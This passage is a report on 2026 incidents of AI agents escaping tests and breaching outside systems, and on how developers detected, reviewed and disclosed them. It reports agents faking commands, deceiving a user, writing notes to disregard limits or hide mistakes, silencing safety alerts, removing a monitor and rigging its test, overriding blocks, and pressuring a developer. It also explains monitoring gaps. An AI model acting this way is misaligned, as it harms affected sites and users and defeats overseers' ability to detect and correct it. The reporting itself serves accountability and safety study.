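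On 10 August, Casar and colleagues in Congress asked OpenAI how many times its models had obtained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Casar (2026), a footnote in the reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. Casar's complaint is dated 2 September, two days before the wiki story. The footnote may refer only to the internal message board, which was already publicly known. Even so, if Reuters' sources are right, officials knew about the wiki when OpenAI sent the reply.

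Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask when it had become aware that agents were using outside sites and why it had said nothing. Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI staff member who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The staff member gave no number or dates, so the remark supports the idea of a backlog but does not show its size.

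### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British testers

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reported that its own models had broken into outside companies in three cases during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth case, which its first scan of past tests had missed.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. It had told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model instead broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Anthropic and Meta both attributed the incidents to internet access that Irregular had mistakenly left open.

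Anthropic acknowledged that its staff did not notice the break-ins at first. For about two months after the break-ins in May, probably nobody at these companies knew what their models had done. Anthropic and Meta then took days or weeks to say so, and Google took longer. In the meantime, the companies that the models had entered had no public explanation, and at least some may not have realised that anybody had got in.

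The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, caught its cases much sooner. On 28 July, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. The model had begun using real accounts and services outside the limits of the test. OpenAI wrote in its own notice in August that the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

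In another of the institute's tests, an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. The developer did not approve the code. Anthropic does not count this case among its four. The institute itself made the case public in early August. It had less to lose than an AI company would have, because the model was not its own product.

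### Government sites and users' images

OpenAI's agents had also reached government websites, and the most serious known case was in Australia. On 18 June, during an internal test, an agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. A statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. The agent got around the block and opened files that were not public. The portal holds totals on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

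OpenAI found the intrusion in August, during the review it had started after the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Six days after the email, OpenAI published its six reports under its new disclosure framework, none of which covered the Medicare breach.

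The Australian public learned of the breach on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken far too long to tell the government and that emailing a general inbox was an unacceptable way to do it. The criticism is fair, but the government had also kept the breach from the public for 13 days. Officials said they had not been confident about what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported emails and texts that revealed delays and worries inside the government. The government's systems had not detected the breach, so without OpenAI's email Australians might never have known about it.

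Ministers also described the incident as relatively minor. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's visits to three other government websites looked "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, separately found that OpenAI's agents had bypassed controls meant to keep bots out of one of those sites, which belongs to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both accounts can be true, since a program can get past a bot filter and then read only public pages.

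On 25 September, OpenAI said that its models had taken information from the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* reported that an agent got the Census data with login details it had found online. That access is hard to call authorised, even if the information was public, as OpenAI maintains. Transluce also reported that an agent had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education civil rights website. OpenAI replied that much of what Transluce described overlapped with cases it was already investigating. If so, OpenAI knew of at least some of this activity and had not yet made it public.

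The same day, OpenAI disclosed that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the company had run the images through a privacy filter before giving them to the agents. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosts had removed most of the images by the time of the disclosure, according to AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed identifiable people. It also declined to say when the agents had posted them, except that it was before the company tightened its research systems in August.

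According to OpenAI, nobody can link an image to the user it came from because of the filter. This protects users' privacy, but presumably also stops the company from warning the 53 or fewer people concerned. Anyone who appears in one of the pictures will probably get no notice beyond a general announcement, and would have to recognise the picture on an obscure hosting page to know that they were affected.

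Altman admitted that day that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in reviewing and disclosing the incidents. He said the company had to balance transparency against the time needed to review a huge volume of data, and that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe it had seen. Reviewing the most severe incidents first makes sense only if the first look at each one is good enough to show how severe it is. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the agents that would soon attack Hugging Face and decided that the test could continue.

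### Whether one disclosure led to the next

The dates suggest that the notice from Hugging Face prompted most of what followed. The table gives the earliest date on which there is evidence that a developer's own staff knew their agents were involved.

| Case | When it happened | Earliest evidence that the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's role |
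| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | 21 June | 4 September |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | May | Late July | 30 July to September |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 23 September |
| ChatGPT users' images | Before or during August | Not known | 25 September |

Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said they found similar behaviour by their agents after the breach prompted them to search. The breach also prompted the OpenAI review that turned up the Australian case and the search that led Von Arx and her colleagues to the wiki. Hugging Face had good monitoring and was willing to publish within days, before it knew who had attacked it. If it had missed the intrusion or dealt with it privately, most of these cases might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

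For Anthropic, Meta and Google, the order of events suggests that they did not know about the incidents at first. They searched, found incidents that were about two months old and announced them, and there is no public evidence that their staff had known earlier. This is limited reassurance, because the companies hold the records that would show otherwise. If they did not know, then tests ran for weeks at several leading developers without anybody checking where the models had gone.

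OpenAI's position is different, because some of its staff had seen the message board in May and June, and somebody there had looked at the wiki while the agents were still using it. Hugging Face gave other employees and outsiders a reason to ask about things that a few people at OpenAI had already noticed. OpenAI then released some of the answers, but only after Reuters, Transluce or the Australian prime minister had published or was about to.

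In late September, OpenAI appears to have known of several incidents that were not yet public. One person briefed on the matter estimated that by the middle of the month the company had found roughly two dozen incidents of agents behaving in undesirable ways. Reuters counted more than 15 publicly disclosed incidents by 25 September, including some that outsiders had found first. The two figures may not use the same definition of an incident. By late September, OpenAI had told dozens of third parties about improper activity and said that its review would take months.

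## How incidents are found and missed

A company cannot announce or hide an incident that nobody has noticed. Developers find some incidents through their own monitoring and others by searching old records. Outsiders find a few from traces on the public internet, and occasionally a company gives independent reviewers internal access.

### What a developer's own monitoring covers

A developer can monitor its agents in two ways. Ordinary security tools record network traffic, logins and changes to servers, and alert staff to unusual patterns. In a newer method, a second AI model reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task, to look for problems such as deception or attempts to get round safeguards.

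Before July 2026, OpenAI used the second method on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. But the agents most likely to break into something were among the least closely monitored. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had not used the method on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It had also disabled other safeguards in those tests to measure what the models could do.

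After two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Straits Times.

The ordinary security tools raised alerts before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests went on. On 19 July, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems, and a tool flagged unusual requests linked to the software store they had taken over. This alert exposed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the flagged activity played no part in that attack but set off the response to it.

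OpenAI took eleven days to detect the agents, counting from when they got back onto the internet on 8 July, or eight days, counting from when they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The agents set off the useful alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had already cut off their access on 13 July, and says it has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack on its servers began on a Saturday, so weekend cover may have been part of the problem.

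| Case | When the activity began | When somebody noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | About two days |
| Hugging Face breach, noticed by OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July | Eight days |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | Three days at most |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | Six to eleven weeks |
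| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | May | Late July | About two months |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

It is not unusual for a break-in to go undiscovered for eight days. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median time between an intrusion and its discovery was 11 days in the cases it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intruder itself and 26 days when an outside party, such as the police, told the victim. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true delays are longer.

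According to OpenAI's technical report, a group of AI agents needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on one part of a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A defender who takes the average week and a half to detect such an intrusion will find out long after the damage is done.

OpenAI therefore set itself much shorter limits. Its new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune (2026).

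On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training run through a gap in the filter on its DNS requests, the lookups that turn a web address into a machine's location. OpenAI's monitoring caught the activity in about 15 minutes. The automatic stop failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and engineers halted the run by hand. This was a large improvement on July, but the company was watching this run closely.

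OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, uses tools during training or testing. Weaker models can fall outside that rule. The method also depends on the model writing down what it is really doing, and Fortune noted that research, including work by Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents by two criminologists, cites experiments in which penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning made that reasoning less useful to monitors.

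Agents can also interfere with the records. Agents in the July tests wrongly believed that the grader would read a transcript of their work, so they looked for ways to fake it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents made one command look like another in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the examples were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are consistent only if the monitors read a different record from the one these reviewers received, or if OpenAI had not observed the same attempts.

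### Searching old logs

When monitoring fails, the company can go back through its records. OpenAI has described reviewing petabytes of agent logs (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and it mentions millions of training and test runs in its technical report. Staff can't read that much, so they write a rule, or a question for an AI model, and apply it to every record. The rule or question has to describe what they are looking for, which is usually something they have already seen.

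Anthropic's first scan of its old tests missed one of its four break-ins. In one of the four cases, a model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 computers, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows in more detail how a search can go wrong. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The reviewers asked how OpenAI had chosen them and pointed out the limits of the set. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for the name of the folder that held the message board, followed by "zz". Agents began their messages with these letters so that the messages would appear at the top of a list.

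The second search produced 1,196 transcripts. Part of the increase came from agents that had used the board but never attacked anyone. However, Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so the first search, which was designed to find the attackers, must have missed more than half of them. It missed them even though OpenAI knew about the incident and had been investigating it for more than a week.

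The simpler search could also miss agents. About five hours before the main board appeared, agents had been using another board that worked differently, and the rule would not have matched an agent that used only that earlier board.

The reviewers tested how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good check that companies could use more widely, but it works only for a message board or other place that somebody has already found.

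An AI model can search large numbers of transcripts but may misjudge some of them. One such search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked commands, but missed several others, including that of the agent that had started the main message board. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual machines had been reset.

OpenAI used lessons from the July attack to improve its monitors' ability to recognise similar behaviour. It then estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the test was easy because OpenAI had just improved the monitors to recognise this kind of incident. A quiet theft of files, or an agent that never writes to a message board, would be a harder test. OpenAI says it is also adding tripwires and automated probes that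 regularly check whether its controls work, which could give a fairer measure.

These limits matter when a company says that it has found nothing else. In late July, OpenAI said that its review "to date" had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. That may still be true, but the same review found the Australian breach the following month, and a reader in July could easily have taken the statement to mean that little was left to find.

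### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can't see a developer's logs, so they depend on agents leaving traces on public websites. Some of these traces are detailed. For example, agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times and put their queries for FBI crime data into the web address. The university's public statistics page recorded the queries, along with someone's access key, according to Fortune.

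Public traces survive or disappear for reasons unrelated to their importance. The German wiki that agents used as a message board saves every edit longer than 64 characters, while another site they used saves only those over 100. A few deleted pages cannot be recovered. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, draws on almost everything the agents posted on the wiki but none of their reasoning, which only OpenAI has. It could not determine whether the agents were in training or taking a test.

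Transluce, a nonprofit lab, has carried out the most important search by outsiders so far. It used the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address for a user and reports what it finds. Agents that could not reach a website directly had been asking the service to visit it for them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 30,000 such scans, which the lab released on 23 September 2026.

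The first clear case dates from 6 March. An agent tried to get figures on drug enforcement in Thailand by requesting them directly. When that failed, it tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally it put a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests using the same technique appear from mid-April. They fell sharply on the same day as the activity on the German wiki, which is one reason to link them to OpenAI's agents.

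This moved the earliest known activity of this kind back by about two months, to more than six weeks before the first event in OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. That event was on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the company's internal software store. The two dates are consistent because OpenAI was describing one internal system, but they show how much an account of an incident depends on the records its writers searched. Transluce also found similar requests from November 2025, for theme park statistics and Thai government data, but was less sure that the same agents had made them.

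The dataset also showed attempted break-ins. On 25 and 26 May, agents trying to get a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library probed for security weaknesses seven times. Two days later an agent probed Data USA, a public statistics site, 12 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. Transluce saw no sign that any of these probes had worked. But it warned that it could not rule out successes elsewhere, because some scans on urlquery.net are private and agents may have used other services.

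A week later the lab added a second source, a Portuguese web archive that also fetches pages on request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported another failed hacking attempt, against Canada's national archives, and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House and several US departments. It reported no case of agents obtaining non-public information. Since one additional archive turned up new cases within a week, others would probably turn up more.

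Public records are better at showing what an agent did than whose agent it was. In October, volunteers working with Transluce described agents that had used urlquery.net to search historical newspapers, but could not name the model or its operator. In another case, they identified models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and xAI's Grok 4.5, trying to get past checks on a US environmental agency's site. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both. The second case involved other developers' models, but most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because its agents were easy to recognise.

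Theft is much harder for outsiders to spot. An employee who copies files, or an intruder who reads a company's messages, does not leave evidence on a public wiki. Researchers can find a weakness that an intruder might have used, but they still need the company to listen. Those who found ways into OpenAI employees' communications say the company did not listen at first.

### Reviewers whom the company lets in

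Invited reviewers can see a company's logs, but the company decides which logs they see. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but this grew to six because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

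The agreement limited them to seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said agents first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Almost all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and how far OpenAI's own security had failed.

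OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The reviewers kept the right to describe the review's scope and terms, and to say whether a redaction mattered. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

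Critics objected that the method would fail badly in a more serious case. The reviewers had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The reviewers said the agents were often unreliable and expected that some mistakes had gone uncaught. There is no evidence that the agents covered anything up, but the method would be poorly suited to investigating a model that was trying to hide what it had done.

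In OpenAI's favour, it supplied more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, made nine researchers available, and provided more data when the reviewers found the first set inadequate. It also invited the reviewers back, which a company trying to hide what its agents had done that week would be unlikely to do. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handled early warnings. The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent.

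OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but the reviewers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards of several kinds since at least May. The report came out before the public learned of the German wiki. The reviewers had heard about the wider pattern, but their agreement did not allow them to investigate it.

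METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or check investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the reviewers could not run the main model behind the attack, which the company had locked away for safety.

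Anthropic let METR review the misalignment section of its risk report, which argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. In the review, published in October 2026, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

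METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these gave it a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the published evidence would have. This is a rare direct comparison between what a developer publishes and what it knows. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring can help someone exploit those gaps, but outsiders who saw only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

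*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more regular arrangement in January, before any of these incidents. Independent auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security using confidential records and interviews with staff. They would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and return after a serious incident. The proposal borrows from financial auditing and tries to address one of its problems, which is that the company being audited usually pays. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already carry out such reviews, including METR and Transluce, so they have both experience of the idea and a stake in it.

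Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, and Brundage and colleagues judged neither the third nor the fourth level feasible yet.

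## Why a company that knows may not tell

Once staff report an incident to the people in charge, those people decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Even people of ordinary honesty may choose silence, because most of the harm to the company from disclosure comes right away, while silence may never harm it.

### The cost of telling against the cost of silence

A company that announces an incident can lose customers and some of its reputation. The people it harmed may sue, regulators may start asking questions, and a detailed account may show other attackers where to look. Call the total cost T. A company that keeps quiet pays nothing if the secret holds. If the incident comes out anyway, the company pays T and also some extra damage, E, for having hidden it. If p is the chance that the incident comes out, silence is cheaper when

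p × (T + E) < T

or, put another way, when p is smaller than T ÷ (T + E).

Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing an incident would cost a company $100 million, and that a discovered cover-up would cost it a further $300 million. Whether the company can expect to save money by staying silent then depends on how likely exposure is.

| Chance that the incident comes out | Expected cost of silence | Cost of telling | Cheaper choice |
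|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 million | $100 million | Silence |
| 25% | $100 million | $100 million | No difference |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million | Telling |

The chance of exposure can rise from 5% to nearly 100% when a reporter calls with the details. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised use of Mythos the day after Bloomberg reported it, and OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident the day after Reuters did. A company that follows the inequality would act this way, but so would one that had only just learned of the incident.

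Unless the penalty for concealment grows with the seriousness of the incident, a company has most reason to hide its worst incidents. If telling would cost $1 billion and the extra damage stayed at $300 million, silence would be cheaper unless the chance of exposure were above 77%. The penalty also has to be very large when exposure is unlikely. At a 5% chance, the extra damage would have to exceed 19 times the cost of telling. Uber, which hid a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people for about a year, paid US states $148 million to settle the matter. A fine for breaking a legal duty to report would increase the extra damage from exposure.

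The inequality includes only the company's gains and losses. The moderator who spent June deleting thousands of posts from a German wiki would have benefited from an early explanation, but that would not have reduced what OpenAI stood to lose by telling. A decision to stay silent can therefore make sense for the company and still be bad for the public.

### What AI developers stand to lose in 2026

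Some of these costs are unusually high for AI developers at the moment, partly because they hope to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was preparing to do so when Cathedral broke in, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* described OpenAI's share sale as delayed. Bad news shortly before a sale lowers the price. But buyers may sue a company that hid a serious breach from them, so a planned sale also makes concealment riskier. The temptation to conceal is probably greatest for incidents that look minor enough to leave out.

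Developers also compete on release dates, and admitting that a model escaped may mean pausing work on it while rivals carry on. OpenAI executives told staff who were worried about monitoring that tests had to move fast for models to come out on time. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Companies do sometimes accept the delay. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model reportedly proved more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessors.

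Public disclosure also brought political attention quickly. Within days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that threatens human life or the economy, according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident*. Dozens of campaign groups and academics then called for a congressional investigation. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that another lawmaker used Anthropic's disclosure of its own break-ins to argue for her AI oversight bill.

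Admitting an incident is riskier still because governments treat the most capable models as a matter of national security. FedScoop also reported that the Trump administration had used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. A developer that reports a weakness in how it guards such a model therefore risks having officials restrict the model.

Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because in an American lawsuit each side can demand the other's internal documents, and a memo showing that staff saw a problem and let it continue would help anyone suing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. It found that lawyers often take charge of an investigation so that legal privilege protects its findings.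 They then limit who sees the findings, and sometimes ask the investigators not to write a report, which can leave the company itself unsure what happened.

Reuters' sources described something similar at OpenAI, but the company denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation. It also published a long technical report on the Hugging Face attack, in which it admitted that staff had missed early signals. Lawyers concerned only with limiting liability would probably not have allowed that.

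A less obvious reason for silence is that people may doubt the company's motives. In July, OpenAI published a frank report about an internal model that behaved so badly that the company took it offline while building new safeguards. According to the blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI did not post the report from its official account because it feared that readers would see it as self-promotion. That fear was reasonable, because stories about a model clever enough to get around its restrictions can sound like advertising. A company that expects that reaction gains less from disclosing an incident.

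### Good reasons to wait

A company may have legitimate reasons to delay disclosure. One is that the flaw involved has not been fixed. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a software store that many other businesses use, and publishing the details before those businesses had a fix would have put them at risk. Police may also ask a company to stay quiet, or an announcement may warn a suspect, as it would have in the case of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. And a company whose agents have broken into someone else's system should usually tell the victim before it tells the public.

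Each of these reasons stops applying once the flaw is fixed, the suspect is arrested or the victim is told. Most of them also justify withholding the details of an incident but not the fact that it happened. A company can announce that its agents escaped through a flaw in a supplier's product without explaining how to exploit the flaw. The insider case is an exception, because announcing the incident at all would have warned the suspect.

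These reasons do little to explain OpenAI's silence about the wiki. The agents had stopped editing by early July, there was no suspect to warn, and the pages were open to anyone. A company may also wait until it has told the people affected, but the wiki's host said on 9 September that OpenAI had still not contacted him. OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as research.

### Evidence from share prices

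Researchers can't easily measure how often firms withhold bad news, because they can't count the cases that stay secret. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) partly addresses this by comparing cyber-attacks that publicly traded companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outside sources later revealed.

Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month an attack was discovered if the company had disclosed it, and by about 3.6% if the company had withheld it. For a company worth $100 billion, those are losses of $700 million and $3.6 billion. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones.

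A share price already reflects investors' guesses about bad news they haven't heard, so a manager gains less from silence as investors come to suspect an attack. Using the two price falls, Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. This figure differs from p in the inequality above, which is the company's own estimate of the risk of exposure.

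The larger fall may have happened because the hidden attacks were worse, as Amir and colleagues believe, or because investors marked the company down for hiding them. The first explanation would mean that companies conceal the attacks that matter most, and the second that E is large. Both are probably true to some degree, and they are hard to separate using share prices alone. The study also has no data on attacks that never became public, which could be trivial or the ones that companies hid best.

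OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so investors cannot punish it as visibly. But the finding about suspicion fits what happened in the summer of 2026. Before July, few people expected AI agents to break into other companies' systems. Once OpenAI admitted that its agents had, the public already suspected Anthropic, Meta and Google, and their admissions drew less notice than they would have if they had come first. Anthropic may not have known it had anything to admit before then, though, since OpenAI's revelations prompted it to search its records, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

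### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI replaced case-by-case decisions about disclosure with a written procedure. In its announcement, the company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The procedure covers only misalignment, so it does not apply to a theft by an employee or a break-in by an outsider.

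Everyone who can decide to publish an OpenAI incident report works for OpenAI. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish, Gulf News reported. They place each case on one of three tracks, two of which have deadlines of six and twelve business days. Each published report describes the event, any harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an employee who thinks a case should be public can take it to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

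OpenAI says it will lean towards publishing even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and it may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating. Both are improvements on waiting until it had several cases to report together. However, it can delay the details for security or legal reasons, or to let others fix a flaw, and it sets no limit on the delay. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track. The attack is the worst incident the company has disclosed, so even that would have had no deadline under the framework it wrote in response.

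OpenAI describes the framework as voluntary and says the industry has no common standard for disclosing misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company has signed an EU code with reporting deadlines, but those reports go to regulators, not the public. Because the framework isn't binding, OpenAI can change it at any time.

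### Which cases OpenAI publishes

The six reports published with the framework show that OpenAI used to disclose incidents slowly. It discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, including one in which a model used an exposed API key, and published them 114 days later. Under the twelve-day limit, they would have been public by 10 June. In another of the May cases, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite the file. The earliest such upload dates from October 2025, so OpenAI took about seven months to notice the behaviour and nearly four more to publish it. It had known about two cases involving models' summaries since July and August.

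Those summaries were embarrassing. Models working on long tasks write notes to themselves so that they can continue later. In 27 notes, an unreleased model added instructions to disregard its normal limits and wrote that it did not have to be subservient to its user. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left notes on hiding their mistakes, including "Be transparent only if asked."

A report on 20 October was worse for OpenAI, because it showed agents silencing alerts from the monitoring that the company relies on to find misalignment. On 3 October a researcher asked an agent to build tests from feedback that staff had posted on Slack, and told it not to send messages while it searched. The agent first decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working for it warned against silencing them. The first agent then decided that the instruction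 did cover them, and the second emptied the lists of people who received the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but no human would be alerted to them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

Three days later, another agent removed the monitor from software it was moving and replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was missing. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no. OpenAI did not give either case the highest severity rating, the only one that would have paged its security team immediately. It admitted that it had seen several other cases in which an agent started new work with monitoring turned off, and that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

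OpenAI published these cases 17 and 14 days after they happened, which is consistent with its twelve-business-day limit, and before it had finished closing the gap. It also disclosed in its August report on Hugging Face that on-call staff had let the test go on. These disclosures count against the suspicion that the company publishes only flattering cases.

However, the October cases took place entirely inside OpenAI, and the company listed no outside parties as affected (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). Most of the first six reports are similar, since the owner of the exposed key is the only outsider who clearly had grounds to complain. The public has mostly learned of cases with a named victim from Hugging Face, outside researchers, journalists or the Australian prime minister. A report about a deceitful model embarrasses OpenAI, but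 there is no outside victim who could sue. OpenAI has shown that it will publish when T in the inequality is moderate, but it has shown less willingness when T includes an angry government or a claim for damages.

OpenAI uses another procedure for those cases. On 25 September it published anonymous summaries of the kinds of activity it had found, such as using logins exposed online or getting round a site's access controls. It said it would generally withhold victims' names where needed to protect them, and that victims could make the incidents public themselves, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* later reported that OpenAI had told over 100 organisations.

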